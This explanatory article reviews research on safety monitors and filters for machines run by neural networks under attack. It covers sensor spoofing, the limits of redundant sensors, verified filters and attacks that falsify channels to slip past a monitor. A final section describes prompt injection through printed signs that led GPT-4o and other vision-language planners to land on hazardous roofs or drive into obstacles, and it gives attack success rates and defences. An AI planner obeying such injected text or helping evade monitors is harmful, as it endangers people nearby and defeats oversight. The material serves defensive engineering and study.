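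The team also used a small rover that drove along a 20-metre laboratory corridor. The safe machine reduced the rover's lidar data to three distances (ahead, front left and front right) and defined three zones around it. The fallback limited speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe machine triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. The separation added almost no delay, since more than 99% of test messages made the round trip between the two machines in 10 microseconds or less.

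The team then simulated an intruder on the rich machine who doubled the neural network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls, so the fallback repeatedly reduced its speed. The rover still reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

This test supports the claim that an intruder who controls the network's side can't simply drive the rover into a wall. But the test was mild. Nobody tried to break through the hypervisor, and the researchers say it might not count as a proper cyberattack. The rover's safe machine also ran a reduced version of Linux with drivers from the sensor and motor suppliers, so it contained much more unverified code than the pendulum's.

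Running the neural network and the monitor on separate machines also doesn't protect against false sensor readings. On the rover, the safe machine passes its lidar distances to the network, so the network and the monitor rely on the same readings. If an attacker hid an obstacle from the lidar, the network would drive the rover towards it and the monitor would not intervene. Researchers have proved some monitors correct even when part of their input is false, but the rover's monitor has no such proof.

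### What a second channel is worth

Two braking channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together only once in a million, provided their failures are independent. If one cause is behind every failure and always affects both channels, they fail together once in 1,000 uses, and the second channel adds nothing. Most pairs of channels are somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with a factor β, the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause affecting both:

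probability that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here p is the probability that one channel fails.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Joint failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 90% | 900 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Even when only 1% of failures have a common cause, the channels fail together eleven times as often as they would if all failures were independent. The common cause accounts for ten of every eleven joint failures, so slightly reducing each channel's other failures would hardly help.

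An attacker deliberately looks for a common cause of failure, for example by designing one object that deceives both a camera and a lidar and putting it where a collision is likely. If such an attack occurs in one of every 100,000 uses and succeeds half the time, it adds five joint failures per million uses, compared with the one that two independent channels would have by accident. A third channel would reduce the accidental failures to one in a billion but would not prevent the other five if the same object deceived it too.

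An attacker can also defeat the channels one at a time. If a car keeps driving after its backup sensor fails, the attacker can disable that sensor while the car is parked and attack the main one days later. The independent calculation therefore also requires the car to detect a failed backup and respond before the main channel fails.

### Separate sensing

Giving the safety mechanism a different kind of sensor from the function it guards stops attacks that work on only one kind, such as most printed patches. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that combining a camera with a lidar also filters out simple lidar spoofing, because the false object doesn't appear in the camera image.

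In 2021, carmakers expected combined sensors to provide security mainly because they assumed an attacker couldn't deceive all of them at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by designing objects that perception systems using both cameras and lidar failed to detect. The objects worked from different vehicle positions and against more than one method of combining the sensor data. The team also 3D-printed the objects and recorded them with real cameras and lidars, so the attack wasn't limited to simulation.

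Adding radar makes an attack harder but not impossible. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which two small, cheap objects continuously hid a vehicle from a test car with lidar, camera and radar. Attacks can also make a car detect objects that aren't there. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals, and both sensors registered the same phantom object.

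In a more recent attack, the attacker sticks a particular tape over a lidar or camera. A Munich research group presented this "perspective-shift attack" in August 2026, and Laskov (2026) describes it in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026) reports that even an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents.

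The attack requires physical contact, but both sensors are on the outside of the car, and few owners would check them for tape. Lidar and cameras measure differently, but both need a clear view through an exposed surface. Neither account describes an attack that deceived both sensors at once with matching errors, which would be harder than deceiving one, so a car that compares the two might still notice a disagreement. Because the attack targets optical sensors, radar may be a better backup for a camera than lidar is, at least against this method.

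How the car combines its sensor data also affects whether a monitor can check one sensor against another. In early fusion, software merges the raw data before a network looks for objects, so the monitor gets only one set of detections. In late fusion, each sensor has its own object detection and software compares the results, so the monitor has two sets to compare. In either case, emergency braking that reads only the combined list of objects is not a separate channel, so the backup sensor needs its own path to the brakes.

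### Separate reasoning

A cheaper option is to run two different algorithms on data from one sensor, which helps against attacks tailored to a particular network. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested textures that deceive networks estimating distance from a pair of cameras. A texture made for one network also affected others, but had a weaker effect on a network that refines its estimate in repeated steps. A second algorithm may also catch ordinary programming errors in the first.

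Separation can't help when the data themselves are ambiguous. A stereo camera, for example, takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and calculates its distance from how far the point shifted between them. On a striped surface, many points look the same, so several matches seem about equally good, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) found this weakness in two classical algorithms, three neural networks and two commercial stereo cameras. Simple repeating patterns misled all of them. On one camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system.

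If a designer had used one of the classical algorithms to check one of the neural networks, both would still have had to match the same stripes. A designer might well have made that choice, since the two share almost no code and the classical one needs no training data. The pattern also affected a model that combines stereo images with lidar, so adding data from another sensor to the same calculation didn't remove the weakness.

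Repetition alone doesn't always have this effect. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports a test in which a simple repeating pattern on a small patch changed the estimated distance only from 7 to 7.1 metres. But the Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The difference may come from the patterns, the cameras or the algorithms, so a designer can't assume that either result applies to a different camera.

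Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same problem without an attacker, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The team's fix for the classical algorithms recognises repeated patterns and prevents the software from choosing a wrong match. For the neural networks, the team changed the models instead of just training them on more examples. These changes make each algorithm safer, but measuring distance independently still requires another sensor.

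### Cost and the limits of simple fallbacks

One objection to this separation is that it takes extra work and hardware. Nesti and colleagues report that the hypervisor required specialist knowledge, and that they had to divide the rover's ports between the two machines and adjust the arrangement several times. The safe machine used one processor core on the pendulum and two on the rover, which left less computing power for the neural network. Separate sensors are even more expensive, and they can interfere with each other, which is partly why Uber's test cars ran without Volvo's emergency braking.

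A designer can keep the cost down by separating only what the most serious hazards require. Many cars already have a radar for cruise control, and connecting it directly to the brakes costs less than duplicating the whole perception system. With no separate safety mechanism at all, engineers have to show that the neural network and everything it runs on are reliable enough, which is much harder.

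Poor driving by a simple fallback matters little if the fallback rarely has control. For example, a delivery robot that spends 1% of its time driving at half speed under a fallback covers only 0.5% less distance. On the rover, the speed limits had no effect in normal driving because the neural network's speed commands never exceeded 1 metre per second.

Needless interventions can slow driving, and avoiding them can weaken protection. The rover's corridor was about two metres wide, and wider zones at the sides would have caused many false stops, so the team kept those zones small and relied partly on the network's normal speed limit to prevent collisions. This is a weak point because the simulated intruder removed that limit. The rover stayed clear of the walls at 2 metres per second, but the team tested its top speed of about 3 metres per second only against obstacles straight ahead.

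The objection is strongest for cars in fast traffic. A rover can stop in a corridor, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause an accident. To steer the car to the shoulder instead, the fallback has to detect the lane and the vehicles beside the car, which probably requires a camera and a neural network. The fallback then starts to resemble the system it was meant to replace and may fail for the same reasons.

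One way to limit this is to give the simplest part a narrower task. A radar-based brake can prevent or soften a collision with a vehicle ahead without being able to change lanes. A more capable fallback can then drive the vehicle to the roadside, but it shouldn't be treated as equally independent.

### Checking for shared causes

A reviewer can start at the brakes and trace both channels back to their sensors, noting everything they share. A block diagram may show two boxes as separate even though they depend on the same clock or power converter, so the reviewer should ask for tests as well as drawings.

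| Resource | What the reviewer looks for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A sensor, filter or object list that feeds both channels, or sensors behind the same window | Supply a plausible false reading and see whether either channel still brakes |
| Power | A shared battery line, fuse, voltage converter or cooling system | Reduce and then cut the supply at each shared point |
| Maps | A map or position estimate that both channels use to decide which objects to ignore | Shift the position estimate and put an obstacle where the map shows a wall |
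| Clocks | One clock that timestamps both sensors' data or decides when a message is too old | Delay one sensor's timestamps, then make the shared clock jump |
| Training data | The same images, labels or pretrained network behind both channels | Run both on the same difficult scenes and count how often they fail together |

A small clock error can make two working sensors report different positions for the same object. If one sensor's timestamps are wrong by 0.1 seconds in a car travelling at 50 mph, the two reported positions of a stationary object will be 2.2 metres apart. The software may then treat the readings as different objects or discard one of them.

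Shared training data can make two networks fail on the same scenes even if their designs differ. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review models that predict how the surroundings will respond to a machine's actions. They warn that shared data and shared internal representations create failures common to the predictor and whatever relies on it. Counting the errors that two networks have in common can reveal this problem. Suppose each network misses 100 pedestrians in the same 10,000 test images, with one pedestrian per image. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in about one image. If both miss the same pedestrian in 40 images, the second network is a much weaker backup than its own error rate suggests. The reviewer should repeat the count with attacked images, since networks that fail separately on ordinary scenes may fail together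 on those.

The review should also cover sensor software. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) treats sensors as part of the vehicle's trusted computing base, the components that the rest of the system relies on to behave correctly, and warns that malicious code inside them can secretly change their output. If one supplier updates both the camera and the radar through the same server, an intruder on that server could alter both.

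Some shared causes of failure can't be removed. For example, two sensors that watch the same road will meet the same fog. The reviewer should include such causes in the failure calculation. If both channels depend on a clock that fails once in 100,000 uses, and neither can brake without it, they will fail together at least ten times per million uses, however reliable everything else is.

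## Keeping a safety monitor correct when its own measurements are attacked

Even a monitor with its own computer and sensor can fail if an attacker falsifies what the sensor measures. Guarantees for monitors usually assume that the monitor has accurate values for the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that the guarantees that do allow for wrong measurements treat the errors as random, with a rate that engineers can estimate. Those guarantees don't cover an attacker's errors, which have no such rate.

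A guarantee against attackers has to assume a limit on what they can change. One approach assumes that the attacker can alter every pixel of an image, but only slightly. Another assumes that the attacker can set a few sensors' readings to any value but can't change the others.

### From an altered image to a safe command

A *safety filter* is a runtime component that changes a proposed control command only when that command could take the system out of the safe set of states. It can correct a single command and let the learned controller continue, whereas in a Simplex system the fallback takes over and keeps control for a while.

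Rober, Rose and How (2026) designed the filter *GUARDIAN* for machines that estimate their state from camera images with a neural network. It starts from a bound ε on the attack:

|received pixel value − true pixel value| ≤ ε, for every pixel

The filter doesn't know the true image, but under this assumption the true image is within ε of the received one. At each control step, a verification tool called CROWN calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the network could produce for any image that close. The network also makes errors on unaltered images, so the filter widens the range by the largest such error, e:

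range of possible states = [lowest estimate − e, highest estimate + e]

If both assumptions hold, the true state is somewhere in this range.

The filter also needs to know from which states the machine can still avoid harm, much like the recoverable region in a Simplex system. Rober and colleagues identify these states with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbances. Before deployment, a computer works backwards from a final step T:

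V(x, T) = c(x)

V(x, k) = min { c(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state, k + 1) }

Here c(x) is the current safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of the runway. The controller chooses the command u, and d is a disturbance such as wind. The computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The result, V(x), is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if the controller chooses the best commands under the worst disturbances. A state is safe if V(x) is zero or more.

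While the machine is running, the filter gives each command a score, which is the worst outcome over the whole range:

Φ(u) = min over all states s in the range and all disturbances d of V(next state from s)

If the proposed command scores zero or more, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the highest-scoring command.

The car in the earlier Simplex example had to start braking at about 46 metres. Suppose its network estimates a distance of 60 metres. If the verified range is 52 to 68 metres, the car can continue, but if the range is 45 to 75 metres, the car has to brake. The filter is therefore more cautious with images that an attacker could exploit more easily.

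### The taxiing aircraft

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from small camera images, and a simple controller steers. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway under an attack that otherwise steered it off.

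The calculations took 0.032 seconds per step, about a third of the 0.1 seconds available. To check the guarantee, the team simulated 100,000 trajectories from different possible starting states with random disturbances, and all of them stayed on the runway.

For a few metres, part of the range of possible states was outside the runway, and no command could give every state in the range a safe score. The aircraft was still safe because the filter ordered the sharpest possible right turn, which moved every state in the range away from the left edge. The proof requires a direction like this that helps in every dangerous state in the range. If the range extended past both edges of the runway, a right turn would help in some states and hurt in others.

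Designers can check in advance whether such a direction exists near each edge, but the size of the range depends on the image. The machine therefore has to check at runtime that the range is small enough, and designers have to decide what the machine does when the check fails.

### Where the guarantee stops

The main limitation is the assumed bound, ε, on how much an attack can change each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.021 allows a change of about five of the 255 brightness steps, far too little to cover a printed patch. Raising ε to 1 would cover a patch, but it would also allow every possible image, and the range would include every state the network could report.

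The method also needs a lot of computing power. The images in the taxiing test were only 8 by 16 pixels, and a car's camera records thousands of times as many pixels. The value function is normally calculated on a grid of states, which grows quickly as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the aircraft's three variables require a million grid points, and six would require a trillion. The proof also covers only one control input, such as steering. Rober and colleagues applied the filter to a vehicle with two inputs and four state variables, but only because they could split its motion into two independent parts.

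The other assumption is that the network's error on unaltered images never exceeds e. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows what can happen when a range misses the true state. In its simulations, a car followed another car and kept to its lane in various kinds of weather. A second network learned from data which true states might have produced each perception result, and the car acted on the riskiest of them.

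Without this correction, 45 of 54 scenarios ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and added only 2.8% to the driving time on average. In the other 12, the learned range sometimes didn't contain the true state. The ranges contained the true state in only 91.2% of test cases. Fog and rain caused the errors in the other 8.8%, and an attacker would look for these cases.

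### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions are a common alternative to reachability, and they don't require a grid of states. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Suppose a robot must not cross a line, h is its distance from the line, and α is 0.5 per second. The filter allows it to approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. But if the robot overestimates its distance by a metre, the filter still allows 0.5 metres per second at the line, and the robot can end up a metre past it.

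Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, make the condition stricter. One version of their robust barrier function is:

rate of change of h + α × h ≥ γ₁g + γ₂g²

Here g measures how strongly the command affects h, and the designer chooses the margins γ₁ and γ₂. In the robot example g is 1, so with γ₁ = 0.5 and a negligible γ₂, the allowed speed falls by 0.5 metres per second, which exactly compensates for an error of one metre. With an error of two metres, the robot can again end up a metre past the line. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove more generally that the machine stays in the original safe set if errors are small, but is only guaranteed to stay in a larger set otherwise.

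Designers can build this filter without knowing the largest error, but they need to know that error to tell which guarantee applies. Fixed margins can also make a machine too cautious, so Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjusted them while a tracked robot was driving. The filter in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for actuator limits, which matters for a car because its brakes may be too weak to carry out the command the condition requires.

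Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-based filters on a system with one state variable, whose measurements were more vulnerable near one of its two limits. The robust filter with fixed margins was equally cautious at both limits, and the adaptive filter let the system cross the vulnerable one, while GUARDIAN was cautious only where caution was needed. This evidence is limited because the system was very simple and the barrier-based filters were not designed to withstand attacks.

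### How many sensors can be false

GUARDIAN can't help when an attacker takes over a sensor completely and can make it report any reading. The monitor then has to rely on other sensors, and the question is how many it needs.

Suppose a monitor measures the distance to an obstacle with two sensors that are perfectly accurate unless attacked, and at most one is under attack. If one reads 20 metres and the other 60, no algorithm can determine which reading is true. If a third sensor also reads 20 metres, and still at most one of the three is under attack, the two that agree must be right.

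If an attacker controls two sensors, a total of three is no longer enough, because the attacker can make both read 60 metres and outvote the genuine one. The monitor then needs five sensors. In general, if an attacker may control q sensors, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1.

The number is 2q, even though the attacker controls only q sensors, because the monitor doesn't know which sensors the attacker controls. When it compares two possible distances, up to q sensors could be false if the first distance is right, and up to q different ones could be false if the second is right, so the monitor can use only the sensors outside both groups to tell which distance is right.

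Sensors don't all have to measure the same thing. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, use the example of a vehicle on a flat surface with two position sensors and two speed sensors for each direction. One of the eight sensors may give false readings, so the analysis removes each possible pair in turn.

If the pair consists of both speed sensors for one direction, the monitor can still calculate the speed from successive positions. If it consists of both position sensors, the speed readings show how far the vehicle has moved but not where it started. The monitor can therefore reliably enforce a speed limit, but it can't always determine whether the vehicle has left a permitted area.

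### The condition in general

Engineers call a system *observable* if they can work out its state from its measurements over time. It is *k-sparse observable* if this is still possible after the removal of any k measurement channels. Al-Eryani applies the idea to monitors in Simplex systems, using a linear model:

next state = A × state + B × command + disturbance

measurements = C × state + false values on up to q channels

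A matrix H picks out the quantity that matters for safety, such as speed. Now take two possible states that differ by z. This difference is hidden if it never affects the channels that remain after the removal of some set of 2q:

C × Aᵏ × z = 0 on the remaining channels, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The condition is that every hidden difference must also satisfy H × z = 0. The monitor then doesn't need to determine the full state, only the safety-relevant quantity.

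Al-Eryani proves that this condition is both sufficient and necessary for guaranteeing safety against q false channels if measurements have no noise and the monitor reacts without delay. The result applies to monitors that hand over to the fallback only after the safety-relevant quantity has passed a trigger level. A monitor that is always ready to hand over when in doubt can be safe without meeting the condition. Tan and colleagues had already published essentially the same condition for safety filters, but only as a sufficient one.

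The proof that the condition is necessary describes an actual attack. The attacker influences the learned controller to push the machine along a hidden difference, towards danger, and falsifies q channels to erase the effect there. The effect still shows on q other channels, but the monitor can't rule out that those are the false ones and that the machine is safe. This attack is possible only if the controller can push the machine in the required direction, which it may not be able to do with few actuators.

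If the theorem's condition fails, the attack still works when measurements are noisy, because they are the same in the safe and unsafe cases whatever the noise. But meeting the condition no longer guarantees safety. If the noise has no upper limit, even a large disagreement between two sensors might come from noise alone.

The attacker also needs an accurate model of the system. In Al-Eryani's simulations, a 1% error in the attacker's model left visible traces in 92% of cases, and a 0.5% error did so in 76%. However, the theorem assumes the attacker can't switch from one set of channels to another during the attack, and Al-Eryani reports that switching can defeat systems that would otherwise be safe.

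### Results from a telecom network

Al-Eryani tested the condition on a simulated mobile network. A learned controller shifts traffic between six cells arranged in a ring, and a monitor watches for overload. Six measurements come from phones, which an attacker can buy, and two come from counters inside the base stations.

| What has to stay within limits | Number of false channels tolerated |
|---|---|
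| Load in every cell | 1 |
| Load in one particular cell | 2 |
| Load in two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| Load in three particular cells | 1 |
| Total load | 3 |

The number is highest for the total load because the monitor can ignore any difference that cancels out between cells. In a larger set of 32 simulated networks, monitoring only the total load raised the number in 78% of cases. It never helped in networks where load passes along a chain in one direction.

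A designer has to choose safety limits from the hazard analysis, even when a different limit would be easier to monitor. A limit on total load, for example, doesn't protect a single overloaded cell.

A monitor can tolerate many more false channels when it can trust some of its sensors. With three counters in the base stations, it tolerates two false channels if the attacker could alter any channel. If the monitor takes into account that an attacker who controls only phones can't alter the counters, it tolerates six, which is all the phone measurements. It can ignore the phones because the three counters are enough to determine the load in every cell.

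The location of the counters also matters. The monitor tolerated two false channels when its two counters were next to each other, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring, even though spreading sensors out usually gives better coverage. If the cells on one side have too much load and their mirror images on the other side have too little, the effects cancel out at both of the opposite counters, so neither reading changes. Neighbouring counters don't miss this pattern. Al-Eryani warns that the best arrangement may be different in other networks, so designers have to calculate it for each one.

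### Why authentic data can mislead

Authentication protects a message from tampering, but it doesn't show that the content is true. If a truck carries a patch that makes it look farther away, the camera sends an unaltered image with a valid signature, and the network still calculates the wrong distance.

The same can happen in a telecom network when a base station correctly averages measurements that an attacker has chosen, which makes the average untrustworthy even though it isn't forged. Al-Eryani therefore suggests replacing the division into trusted and untrusted channels with a limit on how far an attacker could shift each one.

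An attacker can also create a real danger that the monitor's sensors all measure correctly, for example by using many phones to overload a cell. The outcome then depends on the fallback. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per time step. It wasn't powerful enough when the attacker added five, and better sensors wouldn't have helped.

Comparing reports doesn't solve the problem either. Al-Eryani simulated five software agents and a monitor that scored each one by how well its report matched what the others expected. When one agent made an ordinary error, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. During the attack, every agent correctly reported what it had concluded from false data. No score fell below 0.48, while the load rose to 35 times the safe limit.

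### Safety or availability

When the condition fails, several states remain possible, and the monitor must still select an action. Suppose the car must start braking at 46 metres and its two sensors read 20 and 60 metres. If the monitor relies on the 60-metre reading, the car may crash. If it brakes whenever the sensors disagree, an attacker who controls one of them can stop the car at any time.

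A better rule is to brake only if at least one of the possible distances is too short. The car then brakes at readings of 20 and 60 metres but continues at 60 and 90. This is safe because the true distance is always among the possible ones. But the attacker can still stop the car by making one sensor read 20 metres. Keeping the car safe this way reduces its availability, and no monitor that uses only these two sensors can avoid that tradeoff.

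Al-Eryani compared five monitors during the same attack on the simulated network, without measurement noise. The safe limit for the load was 1.

| Monitor | Highest load | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one possible state, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses the best fit to all measurements | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Hands over as soon as the state is ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |
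| Hands over when the worst possible state passes the trigger level | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but with an outdated estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The best-fit monitor kept the network safe in this test, but it has no guarantee for other attacks. The outdated estimate failed because the monitor needs measurements from several time steps to work out a state, and the result describes the first of those steps. The monitor has to calculate how the state has changed since then before comparing the current state with the trigger level.

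If the noise has a known limit, a monitor that acts on the worst possible state remains safe. But noise adds more possible states, which can cause unnecessary handovers. To avoid them, the system has to satisfy:

observability margin ≥ 2 × noise limit ÷ (trigger level − normal operating limit)

The observability margin measures how clearly a difference in the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the channels left after the worst 2q are removed. In Al-Eryani's network, the margin is 0.913, the trigger level is 0.30 and the normal operating limit is 0.20. The learned controller can therefore run without unnecessary handovers if the noise limit over the monitor's whole observation window is at most about 0.046.

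In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on a real drone. The drone had to stay within a six-metre square while they falsified one of its position signals. With an ordinary safety filter, three of four kinds of attack made it leave the square. When they switched on a filter that considered every plausible position, the drone returned to the square and stayed there.

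The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the second set of position and speed signals was an exact copy of the first, whereas readings from real sensors would have differed slightly even without an attack. If the filter found no safe command, it made the drone hover, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe option.

### When every sensor is false

If an attacker controls every sensor, no genuine channels remain for comparison. The monitor can still check whether the measurements match its predictions, and a careful attacker will keep the difference below the alarm threshold. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate how much harm such an attacker can do. For a system with one variable, their bound becomes:

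largest error = (largest disturbance + gain × alarm threshold) ÷ rate of return

The gain is how strongly the estimate responds to new measurements, and the rate of return is how quickly the system returns to its resting state on its own. Suppose disturbances and sensor noise are each at most 0.1, the gain is 2 and the rate of return is 1. Without an attack, the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 is just high enough to prevent all false alarms, but an undetected attacker can then cause an error of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduces that error to 0.2, but ordinary noise can then trigger the alarm.

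Stafström and colleagues prove that if the threshold is high enough to prevent all false alarms, the error bound under attack is at least as large as in normal operation, and it is usually larger. Designers can accept some false alarms, give the safety filter a larger error allowance, or make the estimate respond less to measurements.

None of this is enough for a quantity that doesn't return to a resting state, such as the distance to another car. The error can grow without limit, and if it grows slowly, it can get past a detector that checks only for sudden jumps.

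### What to calculate first

GUARDIAN and Al-Eryani's condition deal with different attackers, so a designer may need both.

| | GUARDIAN | Sparse observability |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Every pixel, but only slightly | A few channels, by any amount |
| What the designer needs | The neural network, an attack bound and the largest normal error | A linear model and a list of channels that one attack could falsify |
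| What the calculation gives | A safe command at each step | The number of false channels the monitor can tolerate |
| Important gap | Patches and other large changes | Noise and errors in the model |

Designers should first calculate how many false channels the monitor can tolerate. That number depends on the choice of sensors, which is expensive to change later, and no algorithm can make up for missing information. The calculation is also quick for a car, which has few sensors that measure the distance ahead. Al-Eryani's faster method took about three minutes even for a network with 503 channels.

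1. For each serious hazard, write down the quantity that the monitor has to know. For emergency braking, this is the distance to the obstacle and the closing speed.
2. List the channels that provide it, and work out how many a single attack could falsify. An object that deceives both the camera and the lidar counts as two.
3. Remove every possible set of twice that many channels, but keep any that the attacker can't influence. Check whether the remaining channels still determine the quantity.
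4. Compare the observability margin with the expected noise. A simple yes or no can be badly wrong if the model comes from measured data. In Al-Eryani's network, a model error of 0.14% raised the apparent number of tolerable false channels from one to three, while the margin changed by only about 1%.

A car with only a camera and a radar fails this test if even one of them can give false readings, so no voting rule for two sensors can make it harder both to hide a real obstacle and to fake one. With a lidar added, the car passes if only one sensor can be false. If one object can deceive both the camera and the lidar, the car fails again unless the designers can show that the attacker can't influence the radar. That is hard to show, because researchers have hidden a vehicle from all three types of sensor at once.

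If the car passes, a method like GUARDIAN can help it handle small changes to the camera image. If it fails and there is no room for another sensor, the monitor should act on the worst possible state. Designers then have to assume that an attacker can trigger the fallback at will, so they need a fallback that is safe even at the worst moment.

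## Guarding planners that read text and follow instructions

A machine can measure its surroundings correctly and still do the wrong thing if its planner takes instructions from the wrong source. Many newer planners use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. The model reads both the operator's task and any signs in the camera image. It has no reliable way to distinguish the operator's instructions from other text, so it may treat a sign as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. A network that only draws boxes around objects doesn't have this weakness, because it can't follow instructions.

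### Signs that override a recognised hazard

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. Their attacker can put a sign in view and knows the task and the developer's instructions to the model, but can't touch the vehicle or its software. They used three tasks:

- A drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign was on the crowded one.
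- DriveLM, a driving system that questions the model about six camera images, had to choose an action such as braking for pedestrians.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a particular police car, and the sign was on a different car.

On the images the team used to prepare the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's option in 72.8% of landing cases, 81.8% of driving cases and 92% of tracking cases. But the paper's text gives a figure of up to 95.5% for tracking, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing.

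The signs also worked on new images:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL followed the signs less often, but it is hardly a safer planner, because in the driving task it mistakenly chose the attacker's option in a third of the images that had no sign.

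In a closed-loop flight simulation, the drone could land on a clear roof or one covered in debris, and it always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. The team also put printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked. Given the vehicle's camera images, GPT-4o commanded it to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside the obstacle. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that a collision was possible, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. A hardened detector would not have prevented this, because the model had already identified the possible collision.

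Newer models have superseded both of these, and tests of some of them gave mixed results. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, found that GPT-5 read signs well but usually left them, including useful warnings, out of its plans. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable devices, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found that larger models were generally easier to mislead. Neither study covers the models that were current at the end of 2026, so a designer has to repeat such tests on the model that will control the machine.

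### Treating scene text as information only

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to stop a misleading sign at the earliest point, before the planner acts on it. The researchers gave models photographs of a robot's workspace and asked for a plan to put fruit in the correct basket, while a paper note in the picture was meant to change the plan. The table shows how often the notes succeeded.

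| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| A second, separate query that checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software that masks all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system succeeded most often, and ordinary labels never did. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The low success rate against Qwen seems to come mainly from the model overlooking the notes, so a more conspicuous note might succeed more often.

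Masking looks perfect in this test because none of the tasks required reading. A robot that sorts medicines has to read labels. When Chang and colleagues filtered all instructions out of the images for an image-editing program, it ignored both misleading text and legitimate warnings. A car with the same filter would drive past a "Road closed" sign. Burbano and colleagues add that road workers sometimes direct traffic with handheld signs. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works in a household, where the robot can know everyone it should obey, but not on a public street.

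Chang and colleagues therefore split the work into three separate model calls. The first lists all the text in the image, the second checks whether that text is a legitimate constraint, and the third makes the plan. On the image-editing task with GPT-4o, the system followed misleading text in at most 5.3% of cases and legitimate warnings in 81% to 100%, depending on how the text was presented. It was much weaker against image noise designed for the particular model, and these attacks succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases.

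The judging step is also a single point of failure. If it accepts text as legitimate, the planner follows that text instead of the user's instruction. A safer rule would let scene text make the machine more cautious but never less cautious. "Road closed" could then stop a car, but "Safe to land" could not override a hazard detected by a drone's sensors. An attacker could still stop the machine with a forged warning.

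### Checking the proposed action against rules

A second defence checks what the planner wants to do, whatever persuaded it. GuardAD, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues describe in *GUARDAD* (2026), does this for driving systems built on language models:

1. A perception network finds road users and traffic lights in the front camera image, and software turns them into true-or-false statements.
2. Rules turn the statements into constraints, for example: bicycle ahead and approaching ⇒ slow down or stop.
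3. Further rules look at the last four time steps, so that the system can anticipate a hazard that no single image shows.
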